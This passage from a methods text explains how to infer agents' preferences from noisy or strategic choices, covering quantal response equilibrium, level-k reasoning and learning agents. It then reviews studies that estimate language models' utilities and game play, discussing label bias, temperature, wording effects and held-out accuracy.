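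Hong and colleagues found that in grid worlds and Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the rewards when their assumptions were likely to hold. They tested simulated biases and a bias derived from real people's play. But they acknowledge that even a simple navigation task can violate the concavity assumption. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is hard to interpret, and that reward functions with opposite rankings can have a small squared distance between them.

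The two sets of results are compatible. Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of parameters fits the data best, whereas the bridge example depends on many reward functions fitting equally well. If we can describe the robot's rewards by a few weights, such as one for time and one for pavement width, we may be unable to add the extra rewards at the bridge, and Hong and colleagues' results then give some reason for optimism. If every step of every route can have its own reward, Skalse and Abate's results are the better guide.

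### Agents that are still learning

Another common source of misspecification is assuming that an agent's policy stays the same while it is still learning. Someone new to a film service may try several genres before discovering that they like thrillers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study an observer who sees a learning agent's actions but not its rewards.

The first analysis assumes only that the agent has no regret in the long run, meaning that its total loss compared with always taking the best action grows more slowly than the number of choices. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer can find good actions simply by assuming that the agent's last action was the best one. The observer's total loss is then at most 1 more than the agent's. For example, if the agent loses 100 over its first 10,000 choices, an observer who copies it one step later loses at most 101. In a task with several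 states, the observer remembers the agent's last action in each state, and the extra loss is at most the number of states.

This shows only which action the agent prefers in each state. A robot that takes the alley from the first day has no regret whether the alley is much better than every other road or all the roads are equally good. Its behaviour is the same in both cases, so no method can guarantee that the error in the estimated rewards will shrink. Only mistakes that depend on how much worse an action is would reveal the rest of the robot's ranking.

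Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore also study an agent that is noisily rational with respect to its current estimate of the rewards, which approaches the true rewards over time. The observer counts how often the agent has taken each action and uses the noisy-choice formula to infer the rewards from these counts. The agent's early choices distort the observer's estimates, but their influence fades. Suppose that a robot chooses at random between the alley and another road for its first 100 trips, then takes the alley 88% of the time. With β at 1, the true difference in utility between the roads is about 2. The observer's estimate is 1.67 after 1,000 trips and 1.96 after 10,000.

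If the agent learns fast enough, the observer's average error tends to zero, provided the observer knows β and fixes the sum of the rewards. The bound is weak for actions the agent rarely takes and states it rarely visits. Similar guarantees for predicting the agent's full choice probabilities, rather than its rewards, are still conjectural. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that a perfectly noisily rational agent would have to estimate the value of every action exactly, so this model leaves out the limits on what real agents can compute.

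### Choosing a model and noticing when it is wrong

We should choose which models to try based on what we know about how the agent works. If the robot's engineers tell us that it searches three turns ahead, we should include that limit in the model instead of treating its effects as noise. If we don't know the mechanism, we should compare a few plausible types of error before estimating any of them precisely, since Chan and colleagues' results suggest that the type of error often matters more than its exact strength. If we only need to know the agent's favourite option, and the agent chooses it most often in every situation, a noisy rationality model may be enough.

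It is also worth limiting the rewards to a few features that the agent could plausibly care about, and repeating the inference with slightly different discount rates and dynamics. If the robot's inferred ranking changes when we move the discount factor from 0.8 to 0.801, we should not rely on it. Some other signs point to particular problems:

| Sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Choices about the near future imply a discount factor below 0.909, and choices about the distant future imply one above it | The agent does not discount exponentially |
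| The fitted β is near 0, but the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation | Its errors are systematic |
| Errors depend on how many turns a route needs and not on how much time it saves | The agent has a limited search |
| The inferred rewards include very large gains and losses that almost cancel | The data do not determine the rewards, so the result depends on the assumed discount rate or dynamics |
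| Early and late choices give different estimates | The agent is still learning, or its preferences have changed |

These signs do not prove the suggested explanation. A robot that avoids routes with many turns may be limited in how it searches, or it may dislike turning. Reading the turns out to it would help distinguish the two explanations.

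## Inferring preferences from games when agents do not best-respond

To infer the delivery robot's preferences, the observer needs to know what it believes about routes and gates. If a second robot may be in the alley, the observer also needs to know what the first robot expects the second to do.

The alley takes six minutes, or fourteen if both robots use it, and the canal road takes nine. If the other robot takes the alley with probability q, the alley takes 6 + 8q minutes on average, so it is the best response when q is below 3/8. Suppose the other robot takes the alley one morning in four, so that the alley takes eight minutes on average, but our robot still chooses the canal road. It may prefer wide pavements, it may wrongly believe that the other robot is usually in the alley, or it may know the right figure and fail to act on it. Telling the robot the figure would correct a false belief,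 but if it still chose the canal road, we could not tell whether it had an unusual preference or was failing to act on the figure.

### Quantal response equilibrium

In 1995 the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey extended noisy rationality to games. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), each player chooses an action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), as a single agent does, but the expected utility depends on the other players' choice probabilities. The probabilities form an equilibrium if each player's probabilities follow this rule given everyone else's. As β grows, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which every strategy is a best response to the others.

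If each robot's utility is minus its travel time, the alley's expected utility is 3 − 8q higher than the canal road's. When β is 1 and both robots take the alley with the same probability q, q must equal 1/(1 + exp(8q − 3)), so q is about 0.42. In the Nash equilibrium where both robots behave alike, q is 0.375.

The same game has another QRE, in which one robot takes the alley on 95% of mornings and the other on 1%. The robots' preferences and β are the same in both equilibria, so an observer who assumed the wrong equilibrium would misread their choices. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this problem, with alternative solutions in six of the games it analysed for the model GPT-OSS.

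QRE also assumes that players are right about each other's probabilities. Suppose our robot has a β of 1 and wrongly believes that the other robot chooses its route by tossing a coin. Our robot expects the alley to take ten minutes, so it takes the alley on 27% of mornings. The other robot actually takes the alley on 25% of mornings, which makes the alley a minute faster than the canal road. An observer who assumed correct beliefs would expect our robot to take the alley on 73% of mornings, and would explain the difference by inferring that it dislikes the alley as much as two extra minutes of travel.

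### Level-k reasoning

In level-k models, players can be wrong about each other. A level-0 player does not reason strategically and is often assumed to choose at random. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. A level-1 robot expects the other robot to choose at random and takes the canal road. A level-2 robot expects the other to take the canal road, so it takes the alley, and a level-3 robot expects the other to take the alley, so it takes the canal road. Even if we know that a robot cares only about time, we can therefore infer from a single choice only whether its level is odd or even.

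Researchers can distinguish levels of reasoning with a beauty contest, in which players guess a number from 0 to 100 and the closest guess to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 guesses average 50, level 1 guesses 33.3, level 2 guesses 22.2 and level 3 guesses 14.8. In the Nash equilibrium, everyone guesses 0. In experiments Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, people guessed about 37 on average.

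A player's level depends on both how deeply it can reason and how deeply it expects others to reason. A player who understood the game perfectly but expected an average guess of 37 would guess about 25, close to level 2. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites an experiment in which frontier models guessed around 18 where people guessed 37. The models reasoned further than people did, but 18 would be too low to be the best guess against those people.

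### Noise, generosity or expected reciprocity

Suppose that an agent loses 2 points by cooperating and gives the other player 3, and that it cooperates in 40% of rounds. Within a single round, the agent loses 2 points by cooperating whatever the other player does, so its beliefs about the other player's current move do not matter.

If the agent is selfish, its log-odds of cooperating are −2β. They are ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.405, so β is about 0.20. The agent may instead give the other player's payoff a weight w. With β at 1, we then have

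3w − 2 = −0.405

and w is about 0.53. Intermediate values of β fit equally well with smaller weights, and as β grows the weight approaches 2/3, where the agent is indifferent.

We can separate the two explanations by raising the benefit to 6. The selfish model still predicts 40%, because the cost has not changed. The generous model predicts a log-odds of 6 × 0.53 − 2, or about 1.19, so the agent would cooperate in 77% of rounds. With 25 rounds, the standard error would be about ten percentage points, so a gap of 37 points would be easy to see. The new rate also lets us estimate β and w together. For example, if the agent cooperated in half of the rounds, β would be about 0.41 and w would be 1/3.

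In repeated play, a selfish agent may also cooperate because it believes that doing so raises by r the chance that the other player cooperates next time. If the other player's cooperation is worth 3 to it, the agent expects to gain 3r − 2, so an r of 0.53 fits just as well as a w of 0.53. Doubling both players' benefits would not distinguish these explanations, but changing one benefit at a time would. The table also includes an agent that simply picks the option labelled A, which means cooperate, in 40% of rounds.

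| Game | Selfish noise | Generosity | Expected reciprocity | Habit of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Other player receives 6 if the agent cooperates | 40% | 77% | 40% | 40% |
| Agent receives 6 if the other player cooperates | 40% | 40% | 77% | 40% |
| Labels swapped | 40% | 40% | 40% | 60% |

### What a fitted rationality parameter measures

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) re-examined 1,855 games among seven language models and corrected their earlier results. One game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When the partner cooperates, a player who also cooperates gets 2 points fewer than by defecting, and the partner gets 3 more, as in our example.

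Among valid answers, the models cooperated in 89% to 95% of rounds, depending on the stage of the game. Yet the best-fitting β was 0, the value for random choice, for all six models with usable data. When β cannot be negative, the estimate is 0 whenever an agent's actions score no better than random ones on the assumed utilities. Here, those utilities were the model's own points, with a rough allowance for future rounds. The models cooperated too consistently to be choosing at random, so the estimate is a sign that the assumed utilities were wrong.

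Expected reciprocity is a more plausible explanation for the models' cooperation than generosity. The games lasted 15 rounds, but the prompts did not include this number, and cooperating can be a selfish best response when a game may continue. If we instead treated each round as a separate game with a cooperating partner and a β of 1, a cooperation rate of 90% would need a w of 1.4, which means the models would put more weight on their partner's points than on their own.

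The models also played a bluffing game. Each player receives a number from 1 to 6, claims that number or a higher one, and decides which claims to challenge. The higher claim earns 3 points. If a challenger catches a bluff, the challenger gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4. If the claim was true, the challenger loses 2 and the accused gains 2. In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun computed, players with a 1 or 2 always bluff and the others never do. A third of the claims of 6 are then bluffs, so challenging one gains (1/3 × 4) − (2/3 × 2) = 0 points on average.

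The fitted β ranged from 0.53 for Claude Haiku to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini. However, in games not used for fitting, each language model's average bluff rate predicted its choices at least as well as any equilibrium or QRE model, and for most of the language models, QRE did no better than a coin toss. Claude Haiku bluffed 50% of the time with a 1, 82% with a 2 and 88% with a 3, whereas in equilibrium players with a 3 never bluff. Either a reluctance to exaggerate by much or a belief that opponents challenge high claims could produce this pattern.

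As with a single agent, the fitted β depends on the units of payoff. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) cites estimates of β from 4 to 16 for people when utilities run from 0 to 1. In its own setting, where a typical value is $0.005, that range becomes 800 to 3,200. Estimates of β for people and models can be compared only if the payoffs are on the same scale.

Sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a language model's output is, can also change the fitted β. The model divides its scores for possible next tokens by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. If a single token determines the move, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds and the fitted β, even though the model's preferences have not changed. Pechon-Elkins and Chun collected their main data at a temperature of 1. In a small test at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1, Claude Haiku's bluff rate was 57%, 65%,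 50% and 55%, but ten games at each setting were too few to isolate the effect of temperature.

Several models used up their limit of 1,024 tokens on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, and the software silently recorded a default move. In the prisoner's dilemma, it recorded a default defection for 78% of Kimi K2's turns. Pechon-Elkins and Chun have withdrawn the earlier release's claims that Kimi K2 had a β of 1.10 and showed strategic timing.

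Wording also mattered, as it had in GPT-3.5's budget choices. GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time when the instructions described the game as a story about claims and challenges, and 65% to 67% when they gave only a formal or minimal description. Claude Haiku bluffed close to 59% of the time with every description. Only the story version used the word "bluff", so GPT-4o-mini may have been reacting to that word.

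### Whether models revise what they expect

Teo tested models from the Qwen 2.5 family, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in 360 combinations of size, temperature, numerical precision, training and wording. In the beauty contest, larger models mostly made lower guesses, which correspond to higher levels of reasoning, up to 14 billion parameters. The 32-billion model guessed 44.44 at every temperature. This matches no level that starts from 50, but it is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, so the model may have started from 100. The 3-billion model guessed about 0.91 at four-bit precision, which looks like nearly perfect equilibrium reasoning, but it guessed 44.51 at eight-bit precision, so the apparent skill was a result of compression.

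Raising the temperature spread a model's guesses around one value, whereas people's guesses cluster at several levels. Adding noise to one agent is therefore a poor way to model differences between agents.

Teo's second game was a ten-round public goods game. Each of the four players had 20 tokens a round and could put some in a pot, and every token in the pot paid 0.4 to each player. People in the comparison data reduced their contributions by 0.91 tokens a round, while models of every size raised theirs slightly on average. The 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, but when Teo told it which round was last, it kept contributing its usual amount at all but one temperature. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a level of reasoning associated with the type of game and do not revise it during play.

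Level-k reasoning cannot explain the contributions on its own. A player loses 0.6 tokens for each token it contributes, whatever the others do, so in a single round a selfish player at any level above 0 contributes nothing. Each contributed token gives the other three players 1.2 tokens in total, so a player that gives their payoffs a weight above 0.5 should contribute in every round, including the last. This preference fits the flat contributions as well as a retrieved level does, but it doesn't explain why the largest model gave more when the game had no fixed end.

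The lack of defection in the last round also conflicts with a benchmark of 25 models that Teo cites, in which models did defect in the final round. Teo suggests that larger models may be able to reason backwards from the end. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found steady cooperation, but this does not help settle the question because their models did not know which round was last.

### Beliefs that models do not act on

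Earlier models such as GPT-4 often missed the best action in simple two-player games, according to a survey by Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models*. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked for the step at which play goes wrong in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In one of their three types of game, a model repeatedly chose between A and B against an opponent that mixed the two in fixed proportions. The researchers trained linear probes, a simple kind of classifier or regression, to estimate those proportions from the model's activations, and also asked the model for them directly. The probes' estimates were more accurate than the model's stated ones in four of the five comparisons across all the games.

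The models did not fully use this information. In about 95% of the repeated games, a best response to the belief decoded from the model's activations would have earned more than the model's own play. Llama's choices achieved 34% of the possible improvement over random play, and best-responding to its decoded beliefs would have achieved 96% of the rest.

Part of the problem was a bias towards the letter A. When A was the best response, a model often gave it a probability above 0.9, but it gave B much less when B was best. The models still favoured A after the researchers swapped the labels. Someone who saw only their sample game might mistake this bias for a high weight on the opponent's payoff, because choosing A there gives the player 5.4 or 3.5 fewer points, depending on the opponent's move, and gives the opponent 2.7 or 3.6 more.

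A probe can find information that the model does not use in choosing. To test whether the model used the decoded beliefs, Sobotka and colleagues altered its activations to suggest a different opponent strategy. The model's choices moved towards those it would make against such an opponent in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. The decoded beliefs therefore influence actions, but not reliably. The comparison of payoffs also assumes that the models want points. The prompt told them to maximise points, but concern for the opponent could still explain some of the shortfall.

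These results cast doubt on Teo's explanation of flat contributions. Sobotka and colleagues found that Llama's decoded beliefs changed by roughly the right amount in early rounds. If one type of opponent plays A 80% of the time and another 40%, each A should add ln 2, or 0.69, to the log-odds of the first type. Llama's updates became too small later, and their correlation with the correct updates fell below half of its initial value by round 10. A model could therefore revise its expectations and still contribute the same amount. The two studies used different models and games, so they do not directly contradict each other, but constant actions alone do not show that beliefs stayed the same.

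The gap may be smaller in newer models. For GPT-5.4 mini it largely closed in games with two actions, and it reopened with three.

### Correlated choices

QRE assumes that players randomise independently. Suppose instead that a dispatcher tosses a coin each morning and sends one robot through the alley and the other along the canal road. Each robot does best to obey if the other does, so this arrangement is a correlated equilibrium. The robots never meet, although each takes the alley half the time. If they chose independently at those rates, they would meet on a quarter of mornings.

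Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, relax the requirement that obeying is always best. For each recommended action a and alternative a′, they require

Σ P(a, b) × [u(a′, b) − u(a, b)] ≤ γ(a)

where the sum is over the other player's actions b, and γ(a) is the gain from disobeying that the model tolerates. Among the joint distributions that satisfy these limits, they choose the one with the highest entropy. They compared its fit with that of QRE on twelve two-player games, using published human data and 201,600 decisions by six GPT-5-series deployments. The table gives the average divergence between the observed and fitted choices, so lower is better.

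| Players | Correlated version | Ordinary QRE |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.0040 | 0.0093 |
| Two AI models | 0.235 | 0.243 |
| A person and an AI model | 0.100 | 0.089 |

The result for people and AI models provides little evidence about how they interact, because Zhao and colleagues constructed those data by multiplying each side's choice frequencies. This makes the choices independent, as QRE assumes.

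The advantage in the other rows is also weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers measured fit on the same data they used to estimate the parameters. When each player has two actions, the correlated version has four adjustable limits, while the joint distribution has three free probabilities and QRE has one parameter. The AI decisions were one-shot, so without communication we would expect little correlation between players. Two numbers, giving how often each model chose a particular action, would then fit the data almost perfectly. Pechon-Elkins and Chun included a simple baseline of this kind and tested it on new games, which is why their conclusion about equilibrium models is much less favourable. Both equilibrium models also fit AI play far worse than human play.

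Zhao and colleagues take the payoffs as given, so the fitted limits measure departures from those payoffs rather than what the players want. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences and behavioural parameters together. In every game, the models earned more than predicted by parameters fitted only to their answers outside the games. The choices of Muse and Qwen models in the games implied almost no concern for their partner. In a public goods game, they earned a lot while their partners earned little, whereas Teo found steady contributors in the older Qwen 2.5 family. Differences between the models or the designs could explain this contrast.

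Partners did better in two other games, but in those games a player could protect its partner's payoff while pursuing its own. Similarly, a selfish robot that takes the canal road to avoid a jam saves the other robot eight minutes. To estimate how much an agent cares about others, we need games in which helping them lowers the agent's own payoff.

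## Estimating the preferences of language models

Researchers can avoid modelling beliefs about other players by asking a language model which of two outcomes it prefers and fitting utilities to its answers. But the answers may depend on how the researchers ask. Suppose a language model now plans the delivery robot's routes, and we want to know how it ranks them. Every step, from writing the questions to fitting the utilities, can make the model appear to have a preference that it does not have.

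### Choosing outcomes and asking questions

We first need a list of outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed pairs of these to 23 language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and many from the Llama and Qwen families. They asked each model which "implied state of the world" it would prefer and told it to answer only A or B. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so they used a sample, concentrating on pairs with close estimated utilities and on outcomes they had compared less often.

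The list affects how consistent a model looks. If most pairs are as easy to compare as a kayak and an asteroid, a model can answer the few close ones at random and still appear to have a clear ranking. For the route planner, we should therefore include trips that differ by one minute as well as trips that differ by an hour.

A forced choice between A and B also leaves no way to express indifference. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the cross-country comparison with and without a neutral answer. GPT-4o valued lives equally only when it could choose neutrality. This suggests that the forced choice created the inequality. But a neutral option can hide a preference, because developers train models not to rank nationalities. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny such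 a preference if asked outright.

Refusals can bias the results if they depend on which option the model would have chosen. Suppose a model would choose X in 60 cases out of 100 and Y in 40, but refuses in 40 of the cases where it would have chosen X. If we drop the refusals, Y accounts for 40 of the remaining 60 answers. We should therefore report how often a model refuses. However, an answer other than A or B isn't always a refusal, since some models begin their answer with a formatting symbol.

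The model may also be answering as someone else. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B play American politicians and estimated each persona's utilities in the same way. The utilities of the Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez personas had a correlation of 0.98, while those of the Sanders and Donald Trump personas had a correlation of only 0.13. The same weights can thus produce very different rankings, and a model may be playing a persona even when the prompt doesn't assign one. In *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) cite evidence that models also follow assigned personas inconsistently, especially when the persona has uncommon preferences.

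### Swapping the order of the options

Many models favour one label regardless of what it stands for, so researchers ask each question in both orders. Suppose the route planner's log-odds of choosing the alley over the canal road would be 1 without this bias, and the bias adds 2 to the log-odds of whichever route we label A. The planner then chooses the alley 95% of the time when the alley is A and 27% of the time when it is B.

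Mazeika and colleagues average the frequencies, which gives 61% here, or a log-odds of 0.45. This removes the advantage of label A but makes the preference look less than half as strong as it is. With a bias of 6, the average frequency would be 50.3%, and the planner would look indifferent. Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster, in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, average the log-odds instead, which would recover the correct value of 1.

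Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model that always answers A, or always B, whichever order the options are in, is expressing indifference between them. When they averaged over both orders, the fitted utilities predicted new answers much better. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because averaging would cancel a label bias whatever its cause.

Buchanan and Foster's results provide better evidence. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, describing each by its expected return and its standard deviation (how widely the return varies). For the seven models with public weights, they counted how often the model chose the same label in both orders, so that position alone decided the answer:

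| Type of choice | Decided by position |
|---|---|
| One portfolio has a higher return and less risk | 0% |
| One has a higher return, the other less risk | 14% |
| The model's fitted utilities are equal | 42% |

The bias does not seem to be constant, although a constant bias would also produce this pattern, since it would affect only close choices. In Qwen 3 14B, the average bias towards A was 1.38 in log-odds. If the bias were constant, the model would choose A about 80% of the time when the two portfolios are identical, but it gave one label more than 99.9% of the probability. The bias is therefore much stronger when the portfolios are identical, as the indifference explanation predicts.

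Buchanan and Foster say that the bias has no economic consequence because it matters only for identical portfolios. Their own figure of 14% contradicts this, since it comes from portfolios that differ in return and risk.

### Temperature, wording and near-indifference

Even after we balance the order, the planner may choose the alley only 61% of the time. It may be nearly indifferent, a high sampling temperature may be hiding a clear preference, or its preference may depend on the wording. In the table, we ask the question equally often in two wordings.

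| Cause | Temperature | Logit gap in each wording | Chooses the alley in each wording | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-indifference | 1 | 0.45 and 0.45 | 61% and 61% | 61% |
| High temperature | 4 | 1.8 and 1.8 | 61% and 61% | 61% |
| Sensitivity to wording | 1 | 3 and −1 | 95% and 27% | 61% |

The logit gap is the log-odds of choosing the alley at a temperature of 1. If we set the difference in utility to 1 and fit a single β to the pooled answers, we get 0.45 in every row. We therefore cannot tell from a low β whether the model's preference is weak, its answers are sampled with a lot of noise, or its preference changes with how we ask.

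To find out, we can analyse each wording separately and lower the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the planner in the second row would choose the alley 86% of the time. But a logit gap has no natural unit, so we can judge whether 0.45 is small only by comparing it with other gaps in the same model, such as the gap between the alley and an hour's detour.

A language model may also answer some questions at random, regardless of the question. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* accounts for this by adding a fixed probability of such lapses to noisy rationality. A model with a 10% lapse rate gets about 5% of even the easiest two-option questions wrong, whereas a model that is nearly indifferent between two particular options still gets the easy questions right. The study combines fifteen kinds of choice task because no single task can determine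 all the preference parameters.

Mazeika and colleagues usually asked each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1. Ten answers give only a rough estimate of a frequency, with a standard error of about 15 percentage points when the true frequency is 61%. The utilities they estimated for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini at different temperatures had correlations above 0.99. They also found strong correlations across seven languages, several phrasings and labels, and prompts that contained long software logs. However, doubling every utility in one set would not change its correlation with another, so these results do not show that the strength of preferences is stable. The correlation can also stay high when outcomes with similar utilities swap places, as long as much worse outcomes, such as the asteroid, stay near the bottom.

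Buchanan and Foster's portfolio choices were more sensitive to wording. They describe a model's attitude to risk by a number r in the utility function

V = μ − r × (μ² + σ²)

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in per cent. Take a portfolio with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 10% and 30%. The riskier one is better if r is below 5/875, or about 0.0057. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimate of r was 0.0091 when the prompt used full sentences and 0.00015 when it listed the same numbers in a compact format. The first value favours the safer portfolio and the second the riskier one. For Gemma 4 31B, r stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 across three wordings, so its choice would not change. An estimate of how a model trades off two goods therefore needs several wordings, even if the model ranks very different outcomes in a stable order.

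### Reading preferences from token probabilities

When a model answers with a single token and its weights are public, we can read its logits (the scores it converts into token probabilities) instead of sampling answers. This removes sampling error and the effect of temperature. Buchanan and Foster prove that the model's choices then follow McFadden's random utility model exactly, with the logit as the utility and one divided by the temperature as β.

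But this holds for any logits, including those of a model that always gives the letter A the highest logit. A logit measures a preference for a portfolio only if it depends on the portfolio and not on how the menu presents it. Buchanan and Foster therefore check several conditions before interpreting logits as utilities. The models did worst on reflexivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

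Reflexivity requires a model to treat two identical portfolios alike. The score is

1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B))

so a model that splits 50–50 scores 1, and one that chooses A 90% of the time scores 0.2.

Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, adding a third portfolio that is worse than the other two on both return and risk does not change the odds between those two. If the log-odds change by d, the score is 2/(1 + exp(|d|)). McFadden's model guarantees Luce's axiom within a single prompt, but adding an option changes the prompt and so can change every logit.

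| Model | Reflexivity | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 0.301 | 1.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.000 | 0.503 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.122 | 0.968 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.994 |

Buchanan and Foster estimated the scores for the GPT and Claude models from repeated answers because the logits were not available. All twelve models favoured a portfolio that was better on both return and risk, and their preferences rarely formed cycles. But a score of 0.301 means that an option nobody should want changes the odds by a factor of 5.6. The order of a model's preferences is therefore much more stable than their strength, so we should be cautious about using logit gaps to measure how strong those preferences are.

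We can't use these scores to rank the models, because a model that chose at random would score 1 on both tests. Llama 3.1 8B did best partly because its choices respond weakly to everything. One unit of utility changes the log-odds of its choices by only 0.04, compared with 1.48 for Gemma 4 31B. Buchanan and Foster also trained three versions of the Llama model towards the same attitude to risk, with target changes in log-odds of 1, 2 and 4 per unit of utility. Their independence scores were 0.95, 0.86 and 0.50 respectively.

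The training experiments also tested the estimator on models with known preferences. For r targets of 0.0045 and 0.0001, the estimates from new choices were 0.00456 and 0.000087, respectively. The method can therefore recover a preference that developers have deliberately trained into a model, but this doesn't show that a model without such training has an equally well-defined preference.

### What held-out accuracy shows

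The next step is to fit utilities and test them on answers that we did not use in the fitting. Mazeika and colleagues extend Thurstone's model by giving each outcome x its own average utility μ(x) and its own variance σ²(x):

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

A larger variance moves an outcome's probability of being preferred closer to 50% in every comparison. The variance might reflect a vague description, sensitivity to the order of the options or near-indifference, so we cannot treat it only as error.

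The fitted utilities predicted held-out answers better for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The seven models ranked outcomes in four domains: religion, animals, countries and policy. Accuracy on held-out choices ranged from 88.9% to 100% and averaged 94.4%.

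These figures mean that, for each model and domain, a single ranking summarises most of the answers to questions of this kind, but the model may not have a stable preference about every pair. If nine pairs in ten are easy and the model answers the tenth at random, a ranking that gets every easy pair right will still be about 95% accurate overall. Mazeika and colleagues also count a prediction as correct if it identifies the option the model chooses more often, so a 51% preference counts the same as a 99% one.

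A fitted utility function can predict a model's choices accurately even when the prompt controls the model's preference. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) asked six models to choose between lotteries, such as equal chances of $100 and $200 against a 60% chance of $120 and a 40% chance of $140. They fitted many forms of utility function to the choices, using a logistic choice rule, and reported the accuracy of the best. They also gave the models a 13-question test of risk tolerance after a neutral prompt and after prompts that encouraged risk or caution. Higher scores on the test mean more willingness to take risks.

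| Model | Held-out accuracy on lotteries | Risk score, neutral | Risk score, risk-taking prompt | Risk score, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 93.9% | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.9% | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 82.7% | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 |
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | 73.7% | 27.8 | 33.3 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.1% | 24.9 | 31.4 | 21.5 |

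The two models trained to follow instructions ("Instruct") made the most predictable choices, and their scores also changed the most with the prompt. A utility function that predicts 94% of a model's answers to one kind of prompt may therefore predict its answers to another kind poorly.

Wang and colleagues warn against interpreting a utility function before checking that it fits, which matters most for the DeepSeek model. But accuracy can be low even when the utilities are correct. If a model chooses its preferred lottery 70% of the time, the correct utilities predict only 70% of its individual answers. We also need to compare accuracy with a baseline, because if a model takes the safer lottery in 80% of questions, always predicting the safer one is 80% accurate.

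High accuracy is even weaker support for the exchange rates between lives. Mazeika and colleagues fit the utility of saving N people from a country as a × ln N + b, with a separate a and b for each country. If two countries have the same a, one life from the first is worth ten from the second when the first country's b is higher by a × ln 10, or about 2.3a. If a is 1 and the utility of each outcome has a variance of 1, the model chooses the first country 95% of the time when the numbers of lives are equal. If a is 0.2, it does so 63% of the time at the same exchange rate.

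The exchange rate is ten to one in both cases, so it can come from a strong preference between countries or from a weak one in a model whose choices depend little on the number of lives. Anyone who reports such a rate should also report the frequencies behind it. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses a design that could help tell these cases apart, in which one option changes in steps while the other stays fixed. If a model's preferences depend on the number of lives, its choices should change with that number.

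### Expected utility and extra reasoning

The axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which are older than Savage's, apply to lotteries with stated probabilities. The four axioms are completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. If the planner prefers six minutes to nine and nine to seventeen, continuity requires that some gamble between six and seventeen be as good as nine. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leave their ranking unchanged. A planner whose preferences satisfy all four axioms ranks lotteries by their expected utility.

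*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tests several families of language models on these axioms and scores each model by the share of its decisions that satisfy them. Models that reasoned before answering scored consistently higher than those that did not. Tak and colleagues conclude that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements of rationality, and that economic analyses of their choices have no sound basis.

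A failed test may not show which axiom was violated. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) explains that the usual choices in the Allais paradox can be analysed as a violation of independence or as the result of an incomplete ordering. Andrews adds that some axioms, such as continuity, have no content for a finite set of options.

With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B almost always chose the option with the higher expected value. Given a choice between $5 for certain and a 10% chance of $100, it would choose the gamble, which is worth $10 on average. It also showed little loss aversion and took stated probabilities almost exactly at face value, although it strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones.

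This consistency may come from arithmetic. A model that calculates the average payoff of each gamble and picks the larger one automatically satisfies the axioms for gambles over money, even if it has no preference for money. Using lotteries over outcomes that have no numbers attached could reduce this problem. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utility of such a lottery was closer to the average utility of its outcomes in larger models. The same was true when the prompt gave no probabilities. For example, a model's utility for a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election was close to its average utility for victories by the individual candidates, weighted by their chances.

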